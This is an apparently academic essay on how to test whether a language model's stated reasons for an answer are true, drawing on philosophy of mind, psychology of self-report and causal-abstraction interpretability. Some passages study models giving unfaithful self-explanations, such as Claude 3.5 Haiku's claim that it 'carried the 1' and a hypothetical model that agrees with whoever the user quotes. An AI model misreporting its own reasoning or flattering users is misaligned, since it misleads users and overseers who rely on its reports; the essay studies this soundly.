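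Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* defends a more minimal reading of folk psychology, which does not commit ordinary speakers to any particular design of the mind. This reading makes it much harder to argue that beliefs do not exist. But if nothing inside Alice distinguishes her two wishes, it is hard to see what could make one of them the reason she went.

### Folk psychology as a false theory

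Paul Churchland had argued for eliminativism unconditionally in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He thought folk psychology was a theory, and a poor one, because it explained little about mental illness, sleep, memory or learning, had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fitted badly with neuroscience, which he expected to replace it. If he is right, there are no beliefs, so "I believed the expert" is false however the model chose, just as "a witch soured the milk" is false however the milk went sour.

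The usual reply is that folk psychology predicts behaviour very well. If Alice says she'll be in at ten tomorrow, her colleagues know where to find her then, and no neuroscientist could predict this as well from a brain scan. Folk psychology doesn't explain sleep, but sleep may just be outside its subject. The example of Ptolemy's planets also counts against Churchland, because it shows that a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist.

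Churchland's doubt is more serious for language models than for people. Folk psychology developed to explain people, and its success with them doesn't guarantee success with anything else. A model also learned the word "believed" from human writing, so its use of the word is weak evidence that the word applies to the model.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) responds to the Churchlands' eliminativism by proposing to refine folk psychology. He expects researchers to develop more precise categories for AI systems, perhaps starting from "goals", "models" and "probabilities". His notion of an attitude is broad enough that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. For checking self-explanations, this approach seems better than eliminativism, which rejects every stated reason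 and so gives us no way to tell good reports from bad ones.

### A reliable pattern in behaviour

Daniel Dennett required much less of a system's insides. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can predict, without knowing how the program works, that it will avoid losing its queen for nothing.

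In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained the sense in which such beliefs are real. He compared several images of a row of black squares, each with a different amount of random noise. Listing every dot would describe an image, but describing the squares and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description like this, even if the pattern is imperfect. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in someone's behaviour, each with different exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. If "she went to see her assistant" and "she went to send e-mail" predict Alice's behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which was her reason.

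The best-known objection is Ned Block's imaginary machine of 1981, now called Blockhead, which holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and reasons, but it never draws one conclusion from another. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimated the size of such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Since nobody could build Blockhead, rich enough behaviour is good evidence that a system is not a lookup table. But Block's objection still holds in principle, because ruling out a lookup table matters only if it matters how a system produces its replies.

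Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are closer to Dennett than most current writers on language models. They argue that attempts to match internal features or circuits to beliefs and intentions are too fragile. They would start with severe tests of behaviour across many realistic settings and combine these with tools for looking inside. In the vase case, this might mean varying who gives the advice, how reliable the adviser is and what the user needs the answer for.

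In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend explanations based on internal mechanisms but also consider behaviour indispensable. They argue that an internal state represents something only if the system uses it to produce suitable behaviour. The disagreement is therefore more about how far to trust what one finds inside a model than about whether to look there.

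### A hundred rules or twenty

A position between Davidson's and Dennett's comes from a debate about grammar. Noam Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of the rules of their language, meaning that the rules guide their speech even though the speakers can't state them. In 1970 W. V. Quine asked how a speaker could be guided by one set of rules rather than another when both sets fit exactly the same sentences.

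Gareth Evans proposed an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which each of the 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. If "a" stands for John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald. A speaker might rely on 100 separate rules, one for each sentence, or on 20 shared rules, one for each word, plus a rule for combining words. Each sentence has the same meaning under both sets of rules, so we can't tell which set she uses just by knowing which sentences she understands.

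Evans suggested looking at how she gains and loses that understanding. Suppose she learns an eleventh name from a single sentence. If she uses shared rules, she should then understand all ten sentences that combine the new name with a predicate she knows, whereas with separate rules she should understand only the one she was taught. If she uses shared rules and a brain injury destroys her knowledge of a name, she should simultaneously lose her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it.

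Separate rules make such a loss very unlikely. If an injury destroyed ten of the 100 rules at random, the chance of losing exactly the ten sentences that share some word would be about one in 866 billion. Real injuries aren't random, and a brain might store separate rules about John close together, so evidence from learning is useful too.

In 1987 Martin Davies generalized this into what philosophers call the mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure in the speaker to mirror the logical structure of the theory. Wherever a theory of the language uses one rule to explain several sentences, the speaker must have one causal factor that helps her understand all of them. The constraint can even separate theories that differ only in whether they state the rule for combining words once or separately for each predicate. If the speaker stores the rule once, revising it should affect all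 100 sentences, but if she stores a copy with each predicate, revising one copy should affect only ten.

Christopher Peacocke placed descriptions of this kind between the first two of Marr's levels and called the position level 1.5. Such a description specifies what information a system uses, but not the steps it follows to use that information. A speaker with 20 shared rules could look up the name first, the predicate first, or both together. These would be different algorithms using the same information.

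Stated reasons fit naturally at this level. Suppose Llama said, "I used the fact that August is the eighth month." This would be true, because Llama treats August as 8, regardless of how it then does the addition. It would be false of a system that moved round a circle of months without numbering them. Similarly, "I believed the expert" implies that the model used the curator's judgement, without specifying how.

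Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief because a system can use information without believing it. A rat that avoids a food that once made it ill may have a disposition that serves only one purpose, whereas a person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it, give it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance. So an internal state that affects only the choice between the vases would show only that the model used the curator's remark. For "believed" to be right, the same state should also affect related answers, such as the date the model gives for the blue vase and whether it recommends a second opinion.

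### Shared causes in language models

Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge in his sense. As Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Davies required all inputs with the same meaning to share a property that engages the same causal factor. In such a network, "coffee" produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues for a weaker condition for language models, that inputs with similar meanings need only produce similar activations, provided the model then processes them through a shared mechanism.

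Budding relies mainly on an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They corrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored individual activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations close to the output or some in the middle layers had the largest effect. The researchers then edited weights in the middle layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to differently worded questions and its travel advice. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one of them.

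The experiment also shows that the shared factor is limited. Chalmers points out that the edited model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when the prompt starts from Rome and asks for a tower. The model also handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. By Evans's standard, it seems to have a shared rule for questions that start from the tower, but no general belief about where the tower is. Ramsey and colleagues meant more than this by a discrete belief. If Henry forgets that the keys are in the refrigerator, he won't mention them when someone asks what is in there.

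A network can also switch from separate rules to shared ones during training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss "grokking", in which a network for a long time appears only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to handle new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as we would expect if a few shared rules replace many separate ones.

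Beckmann and Queloz also emphasize that general mechanisms and cruder shortcuts coexist in the same model. A model might therefore weigh an expert's reliability when comparing vases but repeat a memorized answer about the Eiffel Tower. Evidence that it used a reason in one case doesn't show that it used a similar reason in another.

### Logging a system's reasons

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to identify a system's propositional attitudes from its algorithm, internal states and surroundings. This takes more than finding which concepts are active, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also requires finding the system's attitude to the proposition, which it might believe, want to be true or merely suppose. If a model says it believed an expert but only supposed for the sake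 of argument that the expert was right, its stated reason is false.

Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a particular queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Reason logging would also show which earlier attitudes played a substantial role in forming later ones, and mechanism logging would identify the internal states responsible. Nobody has a broad and reliable method for any of this yet. With such a log, a checker could see whether a belief about the curator led to the choice of the blue vase.

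To build the log, researchers must find out what the internal states represent. Chalmers says most theories of representation rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. One of his examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They trained classifiers to read the state of the board, such as whether a given square held a black or a white tile, from the network's activations, which showed that the activations carried this information. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board, which showed that it used the information.

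In a similar experiment on the vases, researchers would first look for a state that distinguishes advisers the model trusts from those it doesn't. They would then change that state without changing the prompt and check whether the model still followed the curator.

### Explaining the content of an answer

If Choi's defense of models' explanations is right, most of this work is unnecessary. He argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make sense of the answer rather than a record of activations. People can't report the activity of their neurons either. Choi considers a model's explanation correct if it is consistent with the structure of the subject it concerns.

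Choi is right that a stated reason can be true without mentioning activations. But a claim about the content of someone's beliefs can also be a claim about what caused their conclusion. Clouseau has two good reasons to conclude that the butler is lying. If he inferred it only from his belief about the train, then "I concluded it because the hotel was closed" gives a good argument but a false account of his reasoning. Choi's standard can't separate the reason he used from the one he didn't, since both are consistent with the facts.

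His standard is enough for a user who wants to know whether an answer is well supported, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it "carried the 1" would meet it. But a user who wants to know whether the model would follow a mistaken curator needs the model's claim about what caused its answer to be true.

### Evidence against the stated reason

The table shows what each position would count as evidence against the explanation "I chose it because I believed the expert". Some of these philosophers did not discuss language models, so their entries apply their views to this new case.

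| Position | What would refute the stated reason |
|---|---|
| Davidson | The belief did not cause the choice, or caused it in the wrong way |
| Ramsey and colleagues | The belief was inactive, or the model has no separate state that could count as that belief |
| Churchland | The falsity of folk psychology as a whole |
| Dennett | Another pattern predicts the model's behaviour better than trust in the expert does |
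| Evans and Davies | No shared cause lies behind the answers that the belief should explain |
| Chalmers | An adequate log shows no belief about the expert contributing to the choice |
| Friedman and Duede | The expected behaviour fails to appear in severe tests across realistic settings |
| Choi | The reason would not support the answer, for example because the expert picked the other vase |

The same report can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the model agrees with whoever the user quotes, even a seven-year-old. Its report about the curator would satisfy Choi, because a curator's opinion is a good reason to pick the blue vase. It would fail Dennett's test, because "it agrees with anyone" predicts the model's behaviour better than the report does. Davidson would presumably reject it too, since the curator's expertise made no difference to the model's choice.

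Suppose the model follows reliable advisers and ignores unreliable ones by using thousands of separately memorised associations. Dennett could accept that it trusts experts, but "I trust experts" would be false by Evans and Davies's standard because the pattern has no shared cause. "I believed this curator" might still be true if a single state explained the model's various answers about the blue vase.

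The standard of Evans and Davies seems the most useful for checking an individual report. Like Davidson's account, it treats the "because" as a causal claim, and it specifies what kind of internal cause to look for. It doesn't require a separate component for each belief, so distributed activations are no objection to it. Its weakness is that the checker has to decide which other answers the belief should affect, and people may reasonably disagree.

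Whichever standard a checker adopts, a better test than deleting the curator's remark is to change it so that the curator picks the green vase. If the remark is only deleted, the model might recognise the vases and pick the blue one anyway, as Alice would have gone in to send her e-mail. If the remark is changed and the model picks green, it was not relying only on information it already had. The checker must still repeat the test with a less reliable adviser, and with prompts that mention each colour equally often, to find out whether the model relied on the curator's expertise or merely repeated a word.

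## How human reports have been tested against models of mental processes

Psychologists have long tested people's self-reports by varying one feature of a situation, measuring its effect on what people do, and asking them what affected them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used evidence of this kind to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

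### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found their best-known example by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to find out whether a garment's smell affects what people think of it. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

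Position clearly affected the group's choices, but this does not make every stated reason false. A shopper might have handled the last pair differently and come away thinking it was smoother. "It felt smoother" would then describe her judgment correctly but leave out what caused the impression. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. That may excuse the shoppers for not mentioning position, but not for denying that it affected them. Those denials were claims about causes, and some must have been wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

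In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". Comparing groups shows that a cue had an effect, but not whose answer it changed. On these figures, about half of the expected answers would have come up without any cue, so some students may really have thought of Tide because of their mothers.

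### Readers and observers

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people readily answer questions about these processes, despite being unable to observe them, by judging which causes are plausible. They make these judgments using theories about behaviour shared across their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be repeating a common reason for enjoying parties, after quickly checking that nobody he strongly dislikes was there.

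Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five factors, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such factors would affect such ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

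| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is also more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. So this result gives no reason to think the accurate reports about intelligence were grounded. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36+59 fails the same comparison, since anyone who went to school could have written it without seeing the network.

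The correlations are less precise than they look, because each seems to compare only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. An average can also hide individuals who knew exactly what had swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson also say they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would matter were no better than their subjects' reports.

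All this evidence concerns which features of a situation affected an answer. Nisbett and Wilson had no model of the steps between the situation and the answer, so they couldn't check anyone's account of those steps.

### What people should be able to report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made that criticism in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and supplied a model. They held that people can reliably report only what they attended to, and only while it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at a time and records thinking in steps of about a second or two. The intermediate stages of recognising something, which may take less than a tenth of a second, therefore leave no trace there, and neither do events in neurons.

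Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with arithmetic. Someone who adds 3 and 4 may have "3", "4", "plus" and "7" in mind but can't say how they got the 7, because most adults retrieve it from memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 might hold in mind the 3 carried while multiplying 45 by 7, then the resulting 315, and finally 765, so they should get a report like "I carried the 3" right. Practice can change this, and Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available.

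The model also implies that experimenters should have people think aloud, or ask them straight afterwards about one particular occasion, without suggesting an answer. A person can say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, so it is much better evidence if they bring up X unprompted.

Ericsson and Simon found that reports and behaviour agreed closely under good conditions. In experiments where people sorted cards and stated their rule on each trial, they followed the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is an easy case, though, because a person who has just announced a rule can follow it.

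They argued that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked for information that people never had in memory. Some experimenters asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average, although no one had compared himself with the average at the time. Others asked readers how they would have reacted to a story if a passage had been missing. Many experimenters also waited too long before asking.

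Delay can't explain the stocking results, because the interviewers asked shoppers for their reasons as soon as they announced a choice. Ericsson and Simon would presumably say that the shoppers never attended to position as a reason and so had nothing to remember. This is plausible, but they admit that without new studies they can only speculate about what people attended to in such experiments. Either way, the shoppers gave reasons as easily as people who do remember, which is a problem for anyone relying on reports.

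The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of a series of mental operations. Ericsson and Simon reply that their model places these same things in short-term memory. A person's report of an intermediate result therefore deserves more trust than their report of what influenced a choice. A language model's memory works differently, so we can't assume that the same holds for it, but we can still ask whether the reported item was available to the model when it produced the report.

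### Turning and scanning a picture in the mind

The longest attempt to match a report to a mechanism concerns mental imagery. When people compare two drawings of an object seen from different angles, they often say that they turn one in their mind until it lines up with the other. If they do this at a steady speed, the time t they need should be

t = a + bθ

where θ is the angle between the two views, b is the time per degree, and a covers everything else, such as looking at the drawings and responding.

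Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, found this straight-line relationship using drawings of objects built from cubes. They also compared rotation on the page, which leaves the drawing's shape unchanged, with rotation in depth, which changes it in complicated ways. People were no faster when the drawing had only turned on the page, so they seemed to be working with the three-dimensional object rather than the lines of the drawing.

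In a later experiment with tilted letters, people who knew which letter was coming and had a second's notice of its angle answered in about 400 milliseconds whatever the angle. They said they had used that second to imagine the letter already tilted. If so, they had no turning left to do when the letter appeared, which fits the constant response times.

Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, studied people who reported scanning a mental image. In the best-known version, people memorised a map and imagined a small black dot moving from one place to another. The farther apart the places were, the longer this took, even when the dot passed the same number of things on the way. People also took longer to scan images that seemed larger to them. When the task did not require them to consult the image, distance no longer affected how long they took.

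According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such findings suggested that analog representations play an important part in thinking. These representations vary continuously, as a turning object passes through every intermediate angle. This was awkward for the new field of cognitive science, which had modelled the mind on the digital computer.

### A box that sends Morse code

Zenon Pylyshyn thought the response times revealed what people know, not what their images are made of. He argued that people who imagine scanning a map simulate looking at a real one, and everyone knows that it takes longer to look across a greater distance. People could use this knowledge without being able to state it and without having an inner picture.

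Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, illustrates the point with a box that emits long and short pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except after two long-short pairs. The pulses are Morse code for English words, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so an engineer who opened the box would not find the reason for the pattern inside. The same box would produce a different pattern if it sent words in another language.

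Pylyshyn's test is to change what people believe about the situation and see whether the pattern changes too. If it does, the pattern comes from their knowledge. If it stays the same whatever they believe, it may come from the fixed machinery of the mind, which he calls the cognitive architecture. He points out that people can imagine a baseball following its usual curve or sailing off into the sky, so imagining the usual curve isn't evidence that images obey the laws of physics.

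His own hypothesis is that imagining uses the same kind of representation as other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that he doesn't believe this "in my heart of hearts", but thinks nobody has yet said clearly how images are different.

Borst and Kosslyn (2008) addressed Pylyshyn's objection by comparing how fast people scan mental images with how fast they scan things they can see. The two rates were highly correlated. This is harder for Pylyshyn to explain, because knowing that longer distances take longer to scan wouldn't be enough to produce the correlation. If the correlation reflects differences between people, each person would need some idea of their own scanning speed. But it shows at most that imagining and seeing share a process, which might not use pictures in either case.

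The response times therefore support "I scanned the map" if it means that the person went through something in order, taking longer over longer distances. They are not enough on their own to support the stronger claim that attention moved across a picture in the head.

### Why response times could not settle it

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson gave a general reason for this. He argued that no one can test a representation by itself. The claim that people have pictures in their heads predicts no behaviour until we specify the processes that use those pictures, and a different representation with suitably different processes can predict the same behaviour.

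He proved this for a wide class of theories. Suppose a theory says that a person encodes a stimulus S as the representation E(S), transforms this by a process T, and turns the result into a response by a process D. The response is then D(T(E(S))). Now suppose a rival theory uses different representations, but that a rule f matches them one to one with the originals and can be computed in both directions. The rival encodes the same stimulus as f(E(S)). Give it these processes, applied from right to left:

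- T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹
- D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

T* translates the rival's representation back into the original kind, transforms it, and translates the result forward again, which gives f(T(E(S))). D* translates this back and produces D(T(E(S))), the same response as in the original theory. The rival also goes through matching intermediate states. If each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original theory, it predicts the same response times.

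Anderson worked through the case of a tilted letter R. In an imagery theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid a little at a time until it was upright, and compare it with a stored R. In a rival theory, the mind could store a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them. It could then change the number that gives the letter's orientation a little at a time, without converting the list into a grid. Both theories predict that the time taken will rise steadily with the angle of tilt.

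The proof requires the rival theory to preserve all the distinctions that the original makes, so a description that omitted the difference between an R and its mirror image could not mimic one that included it. Data can still rule out a theory, and they then rule out all its exact mimics too. Anderson thought researchers should try to produce one complete model that fits the evidence, without claiming that no other could.

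Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies he listed was that a propositional theory, which uses statements instead of pictures, deserves equal credit because it can account for the data behind an imagery theory. He has a point, because a number on a list doesn't have to change gradually, and a theorist could just as easily have let it jump from 120 degrees to 0. Anderson's answer is that gradual rotation is also an added assumption in the imagery theory, since a computer can redraw a grid at a new angle in one step.

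Herbert Simon pointed out in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* that two representations can contain the same information but require very different work to use it. To find out whether two lines cross, one can draw them and look, or write down the coordinates and solve a pair of equations. If we knew how long the mind's basic operations take, we could rule out a mimic that needs too many of them. Anderson's proof does not specify those times, and he says that in 1978 nobody knew enough about the brain to determine them.

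Response times can thus confirm the part of a report that is true under every surviving theory. "I turned it gradually" is true of both the grid and the list, because each passes through intermediate orientations, while "I turned a picture" is true only of the grid. The same problem arises in networks, where several circuits or algorithms can fit one behaviour.

### What brain imaging added

Anderson thought that decisive physiological data could settle the question. If someone found a grid of activity in the brain in the shape of the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to insist that this was not a picture. He was less impressed by the evidence of his time, which linked the right side of the brain to spatial tasks and the left to verbal ones, because the right side might hold statements about what things look like.

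Brain scans later gave evidence about where imagery happens. According to Pylyshyn, many people came to believe that neuroscience had ended the debate by showing what images are and where they are. He accepts that imagining and seeing arguably share some mechanisms, which gives some support to people's reports of seeing things in their "mind's eye". But he argues that these shared mechanisms are little evidence of an image's format, since it is also doubtful that vision works by displaying a picture inside the head. This is a good argument against inferring format from location, but it dates from 2002 and so doesn't cover later scanning studies.

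A brain scan also only records activity. Feucht and colleagues moved a total from one of Llama's questions into another and saw the answer change, which is much stronger evidence about what an internal state represents. Anderson's "decisive physiological data" are easier to get from a network than from a brain.

### Choosing a home or a film

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied people's reports about their choices using an explicit model of how people choose. Their five studies analysed data from 1,144 Americans recruited online. Some participants made 100 choices, each between two options with nine attributes each. The options were either imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, or real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue. These participants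 then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and how well various strategies described what they had done.

The textbook method is to give every option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and choose the one with the higher V. Each x is how well the option does on one attribute, and each w is how much the person cares about that attribute. People may also take shortcuts. They can decide on one attribute alone, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. The researchers fitted models of six methods, including combinations of these shortcuts, to each person's choices. Only 40% of people fitted the textbook method best. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, and so probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

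| Options | People | Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | Reported the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 47% |

Guessing would give the right method about 17% of the time. The result for the weights is more striking. The 147 decision scientists who predicted it for homes expected an average correlation of only 0.44. The task was easy for many people, because about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without the people who used one attribute, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

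Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. A person's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore a poor reason to believe their report.

Morris and colleagues also applied a stricter form of Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They gave each of 421 observers all the choices of one person from the earlier studies and paid them for working out how that person had chosen. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than those of the people who made the choices. So the people who made the choices knew something that others did not work out from those choices and common sense.

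This is compatible with the results with the job applicant. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would miss, whereas Morris and colleagues listed every attribute in a table, made people wait seven seconds before each choice, and told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. Ericsson and Simon would expect good reports under these conditions. People may do worse in ordinary life, where nobody lists the attributes for them.

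The choosers' knowledge may not have come from introspection on these choices. Someone might remember turning down small flats, or just think of herself as a person who hates them. Observers of similar age and background did no better than others, and experience of renting homes or watching films didn't help the choosers. These findings count somewhat against this explanation, but the researchers say they can't rule it out.

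### An algorithm fitted to choices

The weights in that study were fitted only to 100 choices, so any mechanism that led to the same choices would have produced the same weights. A person might store a number for kitchen quality, or might just look at the kitchen row more often. The researchers doubt that people could report such details. For example, they doubt that people could say which of two models describes how support for each option builds up until one option wins.

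Most of the evidence about human reports comes from comparing them with behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson compared reports with the effects of a stimulus, Ericsson and Simon with behaviour and an analysis of the task, and the imagery researchers mainly with response times. If researchers had a model of the process at all, it was usually an algorithm inferred from behaviour, and hardly ever a circuit of neurons.

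An algorithm of this kind is enough to refute many reports. If a woman says the kitchen mattered most, but her choices never vary with the kitchen, she is wrong. The algorithm can also support what a report implies about a range of hypothetical choices, such as which home she would have picked if the kitchens had been swapped. It is much weaker evidence about a single choice, because the weights describe her choices as a whole, and she may have picked the last home for its garden.

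Errors in the model can also affect the score. Morris and colleagues argue that these errors add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than measured. That is reasonable if the errors are random. But the questionnaire described strategies taken from the same models, and a person who chose in some other way still had to answer in those terms. If the model and the questionnaire share a simplification, agreement between them can make the report look more accurate than it is. Ericsson and Simon had warned that fixed lists of answers may not match how people think.

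Haiku's report that it "carried the 1" might well have passed this behavioural standard, since the school method predicts most of its answers. A psychologist would look for telltale errors, or for slower answers when a sum requires carrying, but a network that runs every token through the same layers has no comparable delay before a one-token answer. The report failed because researchers could trace and change the network's steps, which nobody has done for a person adding 36 and 59.

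The 0.80 for people and Haiku's failure therefore do not show that people know their own minds better than models do, because the two results came from different tests. A fair comparison would give people and models the same test, and researchers have since adapted the weights task to language models, whose preferences they can set by training.

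## Causal abstraction as a test of a description against a network

Researchers can change a single step of a network's computation, which psychologists can't do to a person whose choices they have fitted with an algorithm. This allows a stricter test of a description. Researchers change one step in the description, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether both give the same result. If the results match for every such change, the description is a causal abstraction of the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system. Their account makes precise an older idea in the philosophy of mind, that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure.

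### Causal models, interventions and alignment maps

A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. The main example that Geiger and colleagues use is a circuit that takes in four binary digits, A₁ to A₄, and compares them in pairs. It has three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ:

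- B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
- B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
- C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

So C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use a version of this task with pictures to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded.

The simplest intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. If we fix B₂ at 1, C equals B₁ and no longer depends on A₃ and A₄. A neural network is also a causal model, with units as its variables and weighted sums in its rules, so we can intervene on it in the same way.

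Comparing the two requires an alignment map, the rule for which internal states of the network count as which values of a variable in the circuit. The map also translates interventions, since setting certain units to certain values might amount to setting B₁ to 0. Under a given map, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the circuit), and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" means computing the values of all the variables. τ translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and ω translates interventions. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit, and run the circuit. The two results must match for every intervention ω covers, so the description has to be correct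 about what the network would have done under those interventions as well as what it actually did.

### A small network that compares pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a network that implements this circuit. It is a simplified version of one for comparing shapes that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, built by hand. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. From the inputs x₁ to x₄, the first layer computes

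- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

For binary inputs, h₁ and h₂ are both 0 if the first pair match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. The other two units do the same for the second pair. The next layer and the output are

- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

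If exactly one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither differs, y is 0. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The minus signs in the last line are essential because with plus signs, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and the network's output would be wrong.

The alignment map assigns B₁ the value 1 when h₁ equals h₂ and 0 otherwise. Similarly, it assigns B₂ the value 1 when h₃ equals h₄ and 0 otherwise. It assigns C the value 1 when y is 0 and 0 when y is positive. The units g₁ to g₄ correspond to nothing in the circuit.

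An interchange intervention tests the map. We run the network on one input, the base, but set h₁ and h₂ to the values they take on another input, the source. We do the same to B₁ in the circuit.

| | Base input 0, 0, 1, 0 | Source input 1, 0, 1, 1 | Base input after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to h₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| g₁ to g₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
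| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C according to the map | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ and B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C in the circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
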